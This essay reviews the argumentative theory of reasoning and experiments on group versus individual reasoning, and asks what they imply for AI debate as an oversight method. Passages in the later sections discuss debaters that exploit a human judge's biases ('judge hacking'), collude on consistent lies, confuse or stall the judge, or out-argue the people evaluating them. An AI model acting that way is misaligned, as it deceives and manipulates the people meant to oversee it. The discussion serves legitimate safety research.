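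Mercier and Sperber reply that their theory doesn't require argument skills to be simply innate. People learn different languages, but the capacity for language may still have evolved. They think most training improves knowledge about arguments, much as a grammar lesson teaches fluent speakers what a verb is. They also report that nobody has found a culture without reasoning. People who can't read solve logical problems in suitable contexts, and Asia's intellectual history is as full of debate as Europe's.

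But a skill can be universal and still be learned. Every society cooks, for example, and children have to be shown how. Kuhn's students also did more than learn to label the parts of an argument, although Mercier and Sperber don't regard essay writing as a basic skill. The accounts may be partly compatible, if people evolved to find simple reasons convincing and learned the stricter rules of deduction from one another.

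### From better discussion to evolved function

The psychologists John Opfer and Vladimir Sloutsky object that even if arguing improves reasoning, it doesn't follow that reasoning evolved because it improves arguing. Similarly, showing that walking strengthens the foot wouldn't show that the foot is built for walking. For that, one would have to show that a foot with a different structure would walk better or worse.

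Mercier and Sperber's theory does predict the group results, but the other accounts can explain them too. Let $A$ be the argumentative theory, $R$ a rival, and $G$ the finding that groups do better than individuals. By Bayes's rule, the odds between the two theories after seeing $G$ are

$$\frac{P(A\mid G)}{P(R\mid G)}=\frac{P(G\mid A)}{P(G\mid R)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(R)}.$$

If both theories make $G$ about equally likely, the first fraction on the right is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. The table shows how each account might explain why groups succeed and why people who reason alone favour their own views.

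| Account | Why groups do better | Why individuals favour their own views |
|---|---|---|
| Argumentative theory | Listeners check what speakers offer | It helps them persuade |
| Individual thinking (Evans) | A group has more ideas and more chances to spot a mistake | A flaw, or a leftover from arguing |
| Inner conversation (Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran) | Conversation is the original form of reasoning | Hard to explain |
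| Collective inquiry (Wald and Smith) | Members share the search and catch errors | Other members supply the other side |
| Joint action (Norman) | Members need a shared view that fits the world | It helps them bring others round |
| Cultural learning (Heyes and Dutilh Novaes) | People learned to reason by arguing | Depends on what they have learned |

Massolo and Traversi found that Argentine students judged arguments more accurately in groups than they had individually, scoring 78 per cent against 71 on factual topics and 77 against 67 on abortion. They say these results align with theories of the social origins of reasoning. One of the theories they cite traces those origins to the pressure on early humans to forage together, and another traces them largely to cultural learning. The results are consistent with both, so they don't give a reason to prefer either one.

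### Evidence that could separate the accounts

The bias towards one's own view is better evidence for choosing between the accounts, provided that it helps people persuade. The psychologist Christopher Wolfe doubts that it does. He and a colleague asked people to write essays for or against a proposal and gave them texts on both sides. The participants read texts from both sides but wrote one-sided essays, even when they disagreed with the side they were defending. In other experiments, readers found essays that mentioned and rebutted the opposing case more convincing. Mercier and Sperber answer that these participants didn't have to think up arguments against their own opinions, which is the hard part, and that writing essays comes naturally to few people. A better test would be whether speakers in live conversation do as well by waiting for objections as by preparing for them.

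The most useful cross-cultural studies would compare societies that differ in how much people argue. An evolved ability would be favoured if adults everywhere were about equally good at judging simple arguments, and the accounts of Heyes and Dutilh Novaes would be favoured if that skill depended heavily on local habits of debate. In 2011, Mercier and Sperber acknowledged that they would have liked richer data from outside the West.

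Mercier and Sperber also report that children argue long before they can reason abstractly, and that they show the same bias and benefit from groups. But Opfer and Sloutsky cite an experiment by Morris and Hasson (2010) in which one puppet said there was a sticker in a box and another said there wasn't. Nearly all the four- and five-year-olds failed to notice that the puppets contradicted each other, although children can tell trustworthy speakers from untrustworthy ones by three or four. Mercier and Sperber accept that judging speakers comes first. To tell an evolved ability from a learned one, researchers would need to know whether children who get little practice in argument acquire it at about the same age as children who get a lot.

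Success on solitary reasoning tasks would support Evans. The psychologist Wim De Neys points out that people who give the wrong answer to a logic problem still take longer when logic conflicts with their beliefs, as if they had sensed the conflict. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball report that people spend longest on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Someone who only wanted support for the conclusion could find it quickly. The people who take longest on these problems also tend to reason more accurately overall. Mercier and Sperber reply that people tried to be logical because the instructions asked them to. They consider it more significant that most people failed at tasks that require little computation.

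Simonson found that adding a third beer made a better one more popular. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb report that this kind of effect grew when people had to justify their choice to others but vanished when the researchers prompted them to think about regret. Connolly and Reb suggest that people who have to satisfy themselves weigh their options more evenly. Mercier and Sperber reply that avoiding regret isn't necessarily reasoning as they define it. But if these people were considering reasons for and against each option, they do seem to have been reasoning. More results of this kind would make the traditional view look a good deal stronger.

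None of this would separate Mercier and Sperber from Wald and Smith, who agree that people reason best together, but studying the effect of trust might. On Mercier and Sperber's account, people who trusted one another completely would have no use for reasons, while on Wald and Smith's they would still need them to pool ideas and catch honest mistakes. Researchers could test whether exchanging reasons helps groups whose members trust one another completely as much as it helps groups whose members are wary.

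### From persuasion to truth

Even if reasoning evolved for argument, argument would not necessarily lead to the truth. The psychologist Robert Sternberg imagines two people arguing about whether a danger is real. Both argue compellingly, but the one who denies the danger is wrong, and a bear kills him. Sternberg concludes that reasoning can't have evolved to serve argument, since being right is what kept people alive. Mercier and Sperber think he overlooks the listener. In their theory, speakers argue for whatever they want others to believe. Listeners create the pressure towards truth, because they gain from an argument only if they can tell whether to accept it.

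Suppose that a proportion $p$ of the arguments a listener hears have true conclusions. She accepts these with probability $g$, and accepts arguments for false conclusions with probability $b$. The proportion of true conclusions among those she accepts is then

$$\frac{pg}{pg+(1-p)b}.$$

If $g$ and $b$ are equal, this equals $p$, and the listener ends up with the same mixture of truth and error that the speakers offered her, however persuasive they are. In Trouche and colleagues' first experiment with disguised arguments, $g$ was about 0.59 and $b$ about 0.34. At those rates, if half the arguments she heard were for right answers, about 63 per cent of the ones she accepted would be, which is an improvement but still leaves her wrong more than a third of the time.

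Discussion may also correct only one kind of mistake, the rejection of valid arguments. In Massolo and Traversi's study of factual topics, groups were better than individuals at recognising valid arguments but no better at rejecting invalid ones. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, individuals were right 51 per cent of the time and groups 44 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

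Careful listeners can also go wrong. Opfer and Sloutsky cite an experiment by Levin and Druyan (1993) in which children discussed science problems that many people misunderstand. Confident children with the wrong answer persuaded classmates who had reasoned better. Mercier and Sperber respond that the best arguments sometimes support the wrong conclusion, as when geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents drift. They attribute that mistake to the state of knowledge at the time rather than to poor reasoning.

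Listeners may have evolved to be more discerning about some claims than others. Pietraszewski notes that it matters a great deal which side of the river a bear is on, so people should have evolved to care about accuracy there, but he sees little evolutionary pressure to care about the accuracy of many other claims. Mercier and Sperber themselves say that most arguments concern local matters, such as who forgot to close the door. They expect listeners to judge moral arguments by their own moral intuitions, so those judgements can be only as good as the intuitions.

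### What AI debate needs

The case for AI debate depends on people judging better after hearing both sides of a question, whether or not reasoning evolved for that purpose. If people learn from their culture how to weigh arguments, a judge who has learned this skill can use it as well as if it had evolved, just as people read fluently although humans didn't evolve to read.

Even if Mercier and Sperber are right about evolution, that is not enough to support AI debate. They describe an arms race in which speakers got better at producing arguments and listeners got better at evaluating them. But those speakers were human, and the same people took turns speaking and listening. An AI system might produce arguments far more skilfully than any human judge can evaluate them, and human evolution does not guarantee that the judge could keep up. We would need experiments with such systems to find out,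 using the kinds of question the judge would face.

If judges perform badly, the rival accounts could still help in deciding what to do. If weighing arguments is largely a learned skill, training might make judges considerably better at it, though Kuhn's students needed many months of practice.

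## Three views of what the theory implies for AI debate

People who accept the argumentative theory can disagree about what it implies for AI debate. The theory might support using AI debate for moral reflection, support it only for questions where someone can show that an answer is right, or support neither use. Few writers have argued directly from the theory to AI debate, so each view draws on arguments made for other purposes.

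An example will help compare the three views. A woman promised her father never to put him in a care home. He has started leaving the gas on, and she is inclined to break the promise. Before deciding, she has two AI systems debate whether she should, and reads their arguments.

### Debate as an aid to moral reflection

The broad view has three premises:

1. People judge other people's moral arguments with the same ability they use to judge arguments about anything else.
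2. Someone who reflects alone mostly finds reasons for what she already thinks, and misses the objections.
3. AI debate supplies the objections.

If all three are true, AI debate should help people improve their moral views. The daughter may have thought of several reasons for the care home and none against it. The system arguing for the promise might tell her about a valve that shuts off the gas automatically, or suggest that choosing the care home would ease her own worry but leave her father worse off. She can judge both points even though neither had occurred to her.

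The psychology behind this view comes from Mercier, who holds that the more people's opinions conflict, the more they evaluate arguments rather than produce them, and the better the outcome. Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, apply the theory to the claim by some critics of deliberative democracy that private reflection changes people's minds more than public discussion does. Mercier, Castelain and colleagues (2017), in *The power of moral arguments*, apply it to morality and suggest that exchanging reasons is important to moral judgement. All these works concern discussion between people.

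Irving and colleagues arrived at a similar idea without citing Mercier or Sperber. They think that looking for reasons and counterarguments is a good way to think, and they wanted to test debate on moral questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe a better answer as the one a person would give if someone had pointed out her biases, she had all the world's knowledge, and she could think for as long as she liked. Debate is meant to approximate this answer. They call it "reflective equilibrium", a term philosophers more often use for a state in which someone's principles fit her judgements about particular cases.

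Irving and Askell offer this as a hypothesis, mainly about how to train AI systems. In their account, debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who will give up a bias once someone reveals it could become less biased, but one who likes to hear her bias confirmed could become more biased, because the debaters would learn to confirm it. They suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, and they don't know whether people are above it.

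Philosophers who write about AI and moral improvement come closer to the daughter's situation. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do more than human teachers to improve people morally only if it strengthened their capacity to decide for themselves rather than simply steering their behaviour. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, reject the idea of an AI oracle that gives the right answers, because it presumes that we already know many things we are still working out. They propose several AI interlocutors, each drawing its point of view from a different wisdom tradition. The daughter might consult one trained on Confucian writing about duties to parents and another trained on the Stoics. These interlocutors would be more like a panel of advisers than opponents in a debate, but they would serve the same purpose of raising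 points she would have missed.

### Only where someone can show the answer

On the narrow view, the daughter's question differs too much from the four cards for the same evidence to cover both:

1. Groups do better than individuals because a member who has the right answer can show the others that it is right.
2. On a moral question, people can show one another facts and inconsistencies, but usually not the answer.
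3. The group results therefore support AI debate only on tasks where a debater could show the judge that an answer is right.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) recounts Aristotle's version of this distinction, between demonstration, which starts from premises that are certain, and dialectic, which starts from opinions that people accept. A debate could establish that the shut-off valve exists and what it costs, but it could not settle in the same way how much a promise should weigh against the risk of a fire.

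The closest published remark to this view is by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*. They think debate is less useful on contested questions because there is no agreed right answer to check the result against. They cite Irving and Askell, who do say that experimenters must know the right answer to tell whether debate found it. But Irving and Askell hope eventually to use debate on questions that have no other source of truth.

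Henselmans and colleagues worry about whether an answer can be checked, whereas the premises above concern whether one person can demonstrate it to others. Nobody at the French science fair could show the others how many goals the teams had scored in the World Cup, though an experimenter could look it up and find out whether an AI debate on the question had helped. Someone worried only about checking would therefore have no objection to such a debate, but someone who thinks that groups succeed through demonstration would have no reason to expect it to help.

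The worry about checking is also the weaker of the two objections to using AI debate on moral questions. It implies that we would struggle to find out whether debate had improved the daughter's judgement, but debate could still have improved it.

Irving and Askell suggest a way to check part of a moral answer. They describe an experiment in which economists sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers, randomly giving them names that sounded white or African American. The name significantly affected whether employers responded. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. Researchers could therefore ask judges whom to call back, add a few steps of debate, and see whether the name made less difference. Unlike the employers, these judges would know they were in an experiment. The method works where people already agree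 that something should be irrelevant, so it would be harder to apply to the care home, where the dispute is partly over what is relevant.

Irving and Askell think a judge needs some facts she can check. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge hasn't, she learns nothing from hearing them argue about whether it was heads. Most practical moral questions meet this requirement because they involve facts about what will happen to people. A defender of the narrow view can accept AI debate on those facts and still deny that the group results support debate on the moral question as a whole.

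### No support for either use

A sceptic can go further and deny that the theory supports AI debate even on logic problems:

1. The theory predicts that discussion will help people who disagree, share an interest in the right answer and argue openly.
2. AI debaters often defend sides that someone has assigned to them, gain by winning whether or not the judge learns the truth, and may argue better than the judge can evaluate.
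3. The success of human discussion is therefore no reason to expect AI debate to succeed, and researchers must test AI debate itself.

Several writers have raised the worries in the second premise, though without drawing this conclusion about the argumentative theory. Irving and Askell say that training rewards the debaters only for winning. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simple mathematical model of debate and find that it captures incentives to confuse the judge or stall. The philosopher Douglas Walton classified dialogues by their aims, and *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* lists among them inquiry, which seeks the truth, and eristic dialogue, in which people try to win at all costs. Mercier and Sperber's evidence comes mostly from people trying to solve a problem together, whereas the reward in AI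 debate is closer to the aim of eristic dialogue.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge another difference, which is that a debater in their game admits defeat by switching to a different argument. They call this unnatural by the standards of human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. If the daughter argued with her brother, he might come to agree with her about the care home and start helping her look for a good one, whereas an AI debater that changed its position this way would lose.

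Assigned sides are easier to deal with, because the original design lets debaters choose what to defend. They matter mainly for interpreting experiments that assign them. Henselmans and colleagues note that a debater assigned the wrong answer tends to be less persuasive and more ready to concede. If so, the right answer may win partly because the debater opposing it argues badly, and these experiments could make AI debate look safer than it is.

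Giving the debaters a shared interest in the truth would be harder. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both for being honest, but nobody can specify in advance what counts as honesty, so the two systems might collude on lies that sounded consistent. The researchers therefore set the debaters against each other, relying on each to expose the other's lies. A sceptic can accept this case for AI debate and deny only that the argumentative theory adds anything to it.

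But the debaters' motives may matter less than they seem to, because Mercier and Sperber expect speakers to argue one-sidedly and listeners to correct for it. The daughter does want the right answer, but she may be unable to tell which argument is better, which is a more serious problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) discusses "judge hacking", in which AI systems learn to exploit the judge's biases. A system might learn that guilt works on people with elderly parents. Its opponent could point this out, but might win more often by frightening the daughter about the gas.

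Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, applies the theory to debate among AI systems and accepts part of the sceptic's case. Researchers usually have similar models work together, which removes the variety and criticism that the theory requires. Pecher proposes using more varied models. The interlocutors in *AI Moral Enhancement* would meet this requirement better than two copies of one model. But Pecher's models debate questionnaire items and revise their own answers, so their success would not show that a person could keep up with them.

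### Four disputed premises

The three views differ over four claims, which later sections test against the evidence.

| Premise | Broad view | Narrow view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged arguments cause the gains in groups | Needs it | Needs it | Can accept it |
| The gains need a demonstrable answer | Denies it | Needs it | Can accept or deny it |
| Moral argument improves judgement | Needs it | Can accept it on other evidence | Can accept it on other evidence |
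| Results from human discussion carry over to AI debaters | Needs it | Needs it | Denies it |

Groups might do better than individuals for reasons that have little to do with argument. A group of five is more likely than one person to include somebody who knows the answer, and if the members vote, some of their errors may cancel out. Someone reading an AI debate alone would get neither benefit. If these were the whole explanation, the group results would not support AI debate, even on the four-card task.

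If arguments do cause the gains, the broad and narrow views still disagree about whether the answer has to be demonstrable. If discussion reliably improved people's answers to questions like the one about the World Cup, the narrow view would be too strict. The broad view would still need further support, because everyone agrees that there is a correct number of goals, but people may not agree that there is a correct answer about the care home.

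To show that moral argument improves judgement, researchers need a standard for improvement, and they can't observe what the daughter would think with unlimited time and knowledge. Henselmans and colleagues suggest judging how well a justification stands up to critical questions, including whether its premises are reasonable to believe and give enough reason for the conclusion. They apply this standard to AI systems, but researchers could also apply it to people. Justifications based on consequences and on duty can both score well, so the daughter and her brother could both improve their reasoning and still disagree. Improving their reasoning in this way seems a reasonable aim for moral reflection, although a higher score would not show that either of them was nearer the truth.

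The remaining premise is that results from human discussion carry over to AI debaters. Irving and Askell proposed studying AI debate by having people play the debaters, and admitted that generalizing from people to future AI systems was "a hard ask". People may lie badly because they dislike it or lack practice, and may give themselves away by tone of voice or by taking longer to answer. An honest debater who beats a human liar might lose to an AI system with none of these weaknesses.

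Someone judging a finished debate also can't say what they haven't understood, as people in a discussion can. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between human experts in which the lay judge took little part and had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, and the judge sided with the liar. In their next debate they let the judge ask questions throughout.

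Replacing the human judge with an AI system creates a further gap. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judges' accuracy but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) uses an AI judge to study debates on subjective moral questions. It acknowledges that such a judge may not replicate human judgement, particularly where the judge's prior beliefs matter.

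## Experiments in which groups outperform individuals

Both the broad and the narrow view of AI debate assume that groups succeed because their members exchange reasons, not just because a group is more likely than one person to include someone who knows the answer. To test this, psychologists have calculated how well groups would do if they could only adopt an answer a member already had. They have also tested the parts of discussion separately, by giving people a written argument without a conversation, or other people's answers without arguments.

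### How many groups should include a solver

In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave Wason's four-card task to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, only 9 per cent chose the right cards, the vowel and the odd number. The others worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 75 per cent of the groups got it right. The success rate was 70 per cent for groups that went straight into discussion and 80 per cent, the figure Mercier and Sperber quote, for groups whose members had first tried the task alone.

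Suppose each student has a probability $p$ of solving the task alone. A group of $n$ students contains no solver with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Psychologists say that "truth wins" when a group adopts the right answer as soon as one member has understood it. If truth always wins, and no group finds the answer without a solver, the formula also gives the share of groups that succeed. With $p=0.09$, that share is $1-0.91^5\approx 0.38$ for groups of five and $1-0.91^6\approx 0.43$ for groups of six. About eight of the 20 groups should have succeeded, but 15 did. On these figures, around seven groups found an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

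Even eight would have been a good result. If groups of five had decided by majority vote, fewer than one in a hundred would have been right, because a group rarely includes three solvers.

The calculation depends heavily on $p$, which was estimated from only three solvers among 32 people (9 per cent). If groups did no more than adopt a solver's answer, the true solo rate would have to be about 22 per cent to account for all 15 successes. At that rate, a sample of 32 would include three or fewer solvers only about one time in 18. That is unlikely but not absurd, since other experiments with this task have found solo rates of up to 20 per cent. These groups probably did more than adopt a solver's answer, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 9 and 75 per cent suggests.

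Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, list two later experiments with the same task. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found that 9 per cent of individuals and 50 per cent of groups answered correctly. In Japan, Mercier and others (2016) found 20 and 63 per cent. A group could outperform individuals just by adopting the answer of any member who could solve the task alone. If 9 per cent of individuals can, groups would need seven or eight members to reach 50 per cent this way. If 20 per cent can, groups of four would reach 59 per cent and groups of five would reach 67 per cent, so the Japanese result may need no further explanation.

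According to Massolo and colleagues, Maciejovsky and Budescu also found that people improved when they competed with one another. This is mildly encouraging for AI debate, because it suggests that people can learn from others who are not trying to help them. But the AIs in a debate may be much better at arguing than the person they are trying to persuade.

In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (2015), Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve the four-card task and estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Their samples included people in the United States, India and Japan, European managers, and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated the gain from discussion, even after the researchers had explained the answer or participants had solved the task in groups. People's doubts about discussion are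 therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't help with puzzles like this one.

### One argument on paper

In 2014, Trouche, Sander and Mercier reported four experiments on why groups do well, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. The first involved no discussion. Forty-two students in Paris each solved three short puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. After each puzzle, they received a sheet with another student's answer and argument. The researchers had chosen two arguments for the right answer and two for the usual wrong one, all of about the same length. Readers couldn't see or hear the other student, and no argument contained phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess".

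Students who had answered wrongly saw an argument for the right answer on 40 occasions, and on 18 of them they switched to it. Students who had answered correctly saw an argument for the wrong answer on 35 occasions and never switched.

A single written argument can therefore correct a mistake, at least on puzzles like these. The finding that no student gave up the right answer is less informative, because those students had already worked the puzzle out and could easily see what was wrong with the argument for ten cents. We can't tell from this how often someone who is still confused would accept a bad argument for an answer she hadn't considered. The judge of an AI debate will often be in that position.

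The second experiment used the puzzle about Paul and Linda, which asks whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. Of 215 people who took part online, 166 gave the usual wrong answer, "cannot be determined", and the usual reason, that nobody knows whether Linda is married. Each of them then read one argument for "yes". Sixty-five changed their answer, and 62 of those could correctly explain why the new answer was right. None of the 19 people who had understood the puzzle from the start gave up the right answer.

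Trouche and colleagues followed this up with further checks. When participants saw arguments for both answers, 21 of the 50 who had been wrong switched to the right answer. When the researchers picked the arguments at random from those earlier participants had written, 41 of 83 switched, so the original result didn't depend on a specially chosen argument.

In the last check, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The answer now depends on whether Linda is married, so "cannot be determined" is correct. Participants saw the same arguments as before, but the argument for "yes" was no longer valid. Only one of 26 people accepted it. These people may have given the right answer without much thought, since it is the one that comes to mind first, but they still rejected a bad argument that closely resembled a good one. This partly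 answers the worry about confused readers, though the sample was small.

In all these experiments, at least about half of the people with the wrong answer kept it after reading a good argument against it. Someone who doesn't follow a written argument can't ask the writer to rephrase it, as she could in a conversation.

### Groups with and without a solver

In the third experiment, 98 students in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, worked on the Paul and Linda puzzle alone, wrote down their reasons and rated their confidence. They then formed 25 groups of three to five and talked until they agreed. Trouche and colleagues analysed 22 groups. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22 per cent to 63 per cent.

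The students had first answered alone, so the researchers knew which groups included someone who had already found the right answer. Eleven groups did, and all eleven adopted that answer. In five of them, a single student convinced companions who had all agreed on a different answer. Three of the other eleven groups also found the right answer, although every member had started with "cannot be determined".

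The formula would have been misleading here. Only half the groups had a solver, because some happened to have more than one, so some groups must have succeeded without a solver. At a solo rate of 22 per cent, the formula predicts that about 63 per cent of groups of four will contain a solver, almost exactly the share that succeeded. A researcher who knew only the averages would have concluded that the groups did nothing except adopt a solver's answer.

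The analysis leaves out three groups. Two of them had a member who had answered "yes" without a proper reason, so the researchers couldn't say whether the group had started with a solver. The third had a solver but gave a different answer, arguing that "married" and "not married" don't cover every case because widowers and people in civil unions may fit neither. If we count this as a failure, truth won in 11 of 12 groups. But the group had understood the logic and was questioning a premise, which is often sensible outside a logic test.

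Afterwards the students worked alone on two new puzzles. In one, the person on the second floor of a building has no dog and the person on the fourth floor has one, and the students had to say whether someone without a dog lives directly below someone with a dog. The answer is yes, whether or not there is a dog on the third floor. The other puzzle looked similar, but its answer was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Thirty-nine per cent solved both, compared with the 22 per cent who had solved the original puzzle on their own.

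This test matters because copying a confident companion wouldn't help a student solve a new puzzle. Of the 55 students who ended the discussion with the right answer, 31 solved both new puzzles. But the 55 include 19 who had solved the first puzzle without help. If all 19 also solved the new ones, only 12 of the 36 students who changed their minds did. Some students clearly learned something they could use again, but many others may have understood the argument during the discussion without retaining it.

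In the fourth experiment, 151 French ten-year-olds worked on arithmetic problems in the same way:

- Three birds take 30 minutes to fly round a mountain. How long do four birds take? (Thirty minutes, though many children say 40.)
- Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left on her shelf and 44th from the right. How many books are there? (There are 76, because adding the two numbers counts the favourite twice.)
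- A collector buys a stamp for 60 euros, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. How much has he made? (Twenty euros, though the tempting answer is ten.)

The table combines these results with those from Neuchâtel. Its first two columns count people and the others count groups.

| Problem | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups with a solver that got it right | Groups without a solver that got it right |
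|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Linda | 22% | 63% | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Birds | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 | 1 of 17 |
| Books | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 | 6 of 14 |
| Stamps | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 6 |

Ideas that came up in discussion may explain why some groups without a solver succeeded. But these groups were also trying the problem for a second time, and the experiment didn't include people who tried again alone. Six of the 14 groups without a solver got the number of books right, but only one of 17 got the birds right, so whatever helped these groups didn't help equally with every problem.

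Children also learned from one another about as well as from an adult. The researchers explained one problem to each class and left the other two for discussion. On new versions of the problems, children who had heard an adult explain the answer succeeded 55 to 57 per cent of the time. Children whose group had included someone with the right answer succeeded 44 to 63 per cent of the time, and the differences were not statistically significant.

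### Hearing reasons and seeing answers

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, separated the effect of extra time from the effect of other people. They gave the bat-and-ball and the Paul and Linda puzzles to 226 first-year students at the University of Lyon, in 12 classes of 11 to 25. For the first few minutes everyone worked alone, writing down an answer after 20 seconds and then once a minute. Students in six classes then discussed the puzzle with up to eight neighbours each, aiming to get the whole class to agree. In the other six classes, students could look at their neighbours' answers but could not talk or write anything else.

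Once students started talking, the odds of a right answer multiplied by about two and a half every minute on both puzzles. At that rate, a class with 25 per cent of its students right would reach 45 per cent after one minute and 68 per cent after two. In the silent classes, the odds rose by less than a fifth each minute on the bat and ball puzzle and hardly at all on the Paul and Linda puzzle.

The right answer spread even when only three students in a class of 24, or two in a class of 14, had it at first. The researchers attribute this to persuaded students then persuading their neighbours. One discussion class started talking before anyone had solved the puzzle, and still had no correct answer by the end.

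People in a discussion may give way because a neighbour insists or because everyone around them has changed sides, and not only because of the reasons they hear. Claidière and colleagues therefore ran further experiments online, where they could add or remove one influence at a time.

Some participants learned how 50 other people had answered the Paul and Linda puzzle. Nobody who had started with the usual wrong answer switched, even when told that 45 of the 50 had chosen the right one. When participants also read an argument for each answer, 62 per cent switched if the majority favoured the right answer and 47 per cent if it favoured the wrong one. Each condition had so few people that this difference could easily be due to chance.

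Authority had more effect. When the experimenters told participants the right answer, 39 per cent of those who had been wrong accepted it. When they added an argument, 78 per cent did. But only seven of the 22 people who accepted the answer without an argument could explain it, compared with 25 of the 40 who accepted it after also reading the argument. A person who asks an AI system for an answer and accepts it is in much the same position as those 22 people.

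The researchers also tested whether an argument loses its force as people pass it on. A participant who had switched to the right answer wrote an argument for it, the next participants read that argument, and so on for eight rounds. The arguments were as persuasive at the end as at the beginning. But the researchers passed on only complete arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that a good argument would survive unaided. In another experiment, some participants read only a fragment of an argument, such as a remark that the answer would be true whatever Linda's marital status. Fragments persuaded 22 per cent of those who had been wrong, while complete arguments persuaded 50 per cent. Of the 26 people persuaded by a fragment, 18 then wrote out a complete argument, which means they had worked out the missing steps themselves rather than just repeating what they had read.

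### When the confident member is wrong

Even if people can learn from arguments, a group might follow whoever sounds most certain. People with the right answer are often more confident, so the group could adopt that answer because of their confidence, even though it would seem that their arguments had persuaded the others.

Trouche and colleagues describe two earlier studies that support this explanation. Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems. In 24 pairs the more confident partner was right, and all 24 adopted that partner's answer. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of them adopted the wrong answer. Both partners may have been wrong in some of those seven pairs, but statistical analysis suggested that confidence had an effect of its own.

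Aramovich and Larson (2013) used similar problems and found that during discussion, confidence influenced people's preferences more than correctness did. They also found that people tended to keep quiet when they were the only one with the right answer and were not very sure of it.

Trouche and colleagues point out that some participants in studies with multiple-choice answers will have guessed right. A lucky guesser is likely to be unsure and has no argument to offer, so her failure to persuade anyone is weak evidence about how well arguments work. In their own experiments, they counted an answer as right only if the person also gave a good reason for it. This is a fair way to test whether understanding persuades people, but it makes the results less representative of ordinary discussions, in which people are sometimes right for bad reasons.

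Their experiments tested in several ways whether confidence mattered. Online participants who were very sure of "cannot be determined" changed their minds as often as those who were less sure. Those who thought most highly of their reasons were more likely to switch, 46 per cent against 30 per cent. In Neuchâtel, four of the 11 groups with a solver had someone else as their most confident member, and all four still adopted the right answer. On the children's problems about birds and books, 11 of 12 such groups adopted the right answer.

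The results were different for the stamp problem. In seven groups, a child with the right answer was not the most confident member, and only four of these groups answered correctly. Johnson and Torcivia (1967) found a similar result when pairs of adults worked on an equivalent problem about a horse.

The arithmetic is simple, since the collector pays 140 euros and receives 160, but the problem is hard to argue about because the wrong answer also seems to have a good reason behind it. The collector sold the stamp for 70 euros and bought it back for 80, which looks like a loss of 10 that cancels his first gain. This reasoning counts the 80 euros twice, once to calculate the "loss" and again to calculate the profit on the second sale. A child may know that the answer is 20 without being able to explain this mistake. When psychologists changed the problem so that the trader dealt in two different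 objects, the share of undergraduates giving the wrong answer fell from 46 to 12 per cent.

Confidence therefore seems to matter most when people can't see what is wrong with the rival answer, or when the person who is right doesn't speak up. Arguments better explain the results on the other puzzles, although the evidence comes from only 16 groups in which confidence and the better argument favoured different answers. A debate in which both sides must speak would at least ensure that the right answer is heard. It would do less to limit the influence of confidence, because an AI system can state a wrong answer as confidently as a right one.

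### Strangers in a chat room

The groups in Neuchâtel and Lyon were students who met in class and had to try to agree. For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos (2021) collected 500 discussions of the four-card task under looser conditions. Most participants were strangers working for pay on a website. Each chose cards alone, discussed the task by text chat in a group of two to five, and then chose again. The researchers suggested talking for five to seven minutes but didn't enforce it, and group members didn't have to agree. Everyone received two dollars, plus another dollar for a right answer.

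The share of right answers rose from 11 to 33 per cent, a much smaller improvement than Moshman and Geil found. In the 18 discussions that the researchers held with volunteers from a university psychology department, the share rose from 19 to 57 per cent.

The average group had just over three members, so at a solo success rate of 11 per cent, about 31 per cent of such groups would include a solver. About the same share of people finished with the right answer, as would happen if every solver had convinced their whole group and no other group had found the answer. But in 43.8 per cent of the groups where somebody finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it, so solvers in the groups that had them must often have failed to convince everyone. Karadzhov and colleagues scored only the cards people chose, so some people who found the answer during discussion may have reached it without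 understanding it.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of these groups. Eleven ended with every member choosing the right cards, and 13 with every member choosing the same wrong ones. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. About half of the 45 groups in which everyone posted reached full agreement, compared with 24 per cent of all 100. Many of the weaker results therefore come from groups with members who took no part. The original researchers had already removed 160 conversations that were too short, were of poor quality or had too few active members, so the gain across everyone who signed up may have been smaller still.

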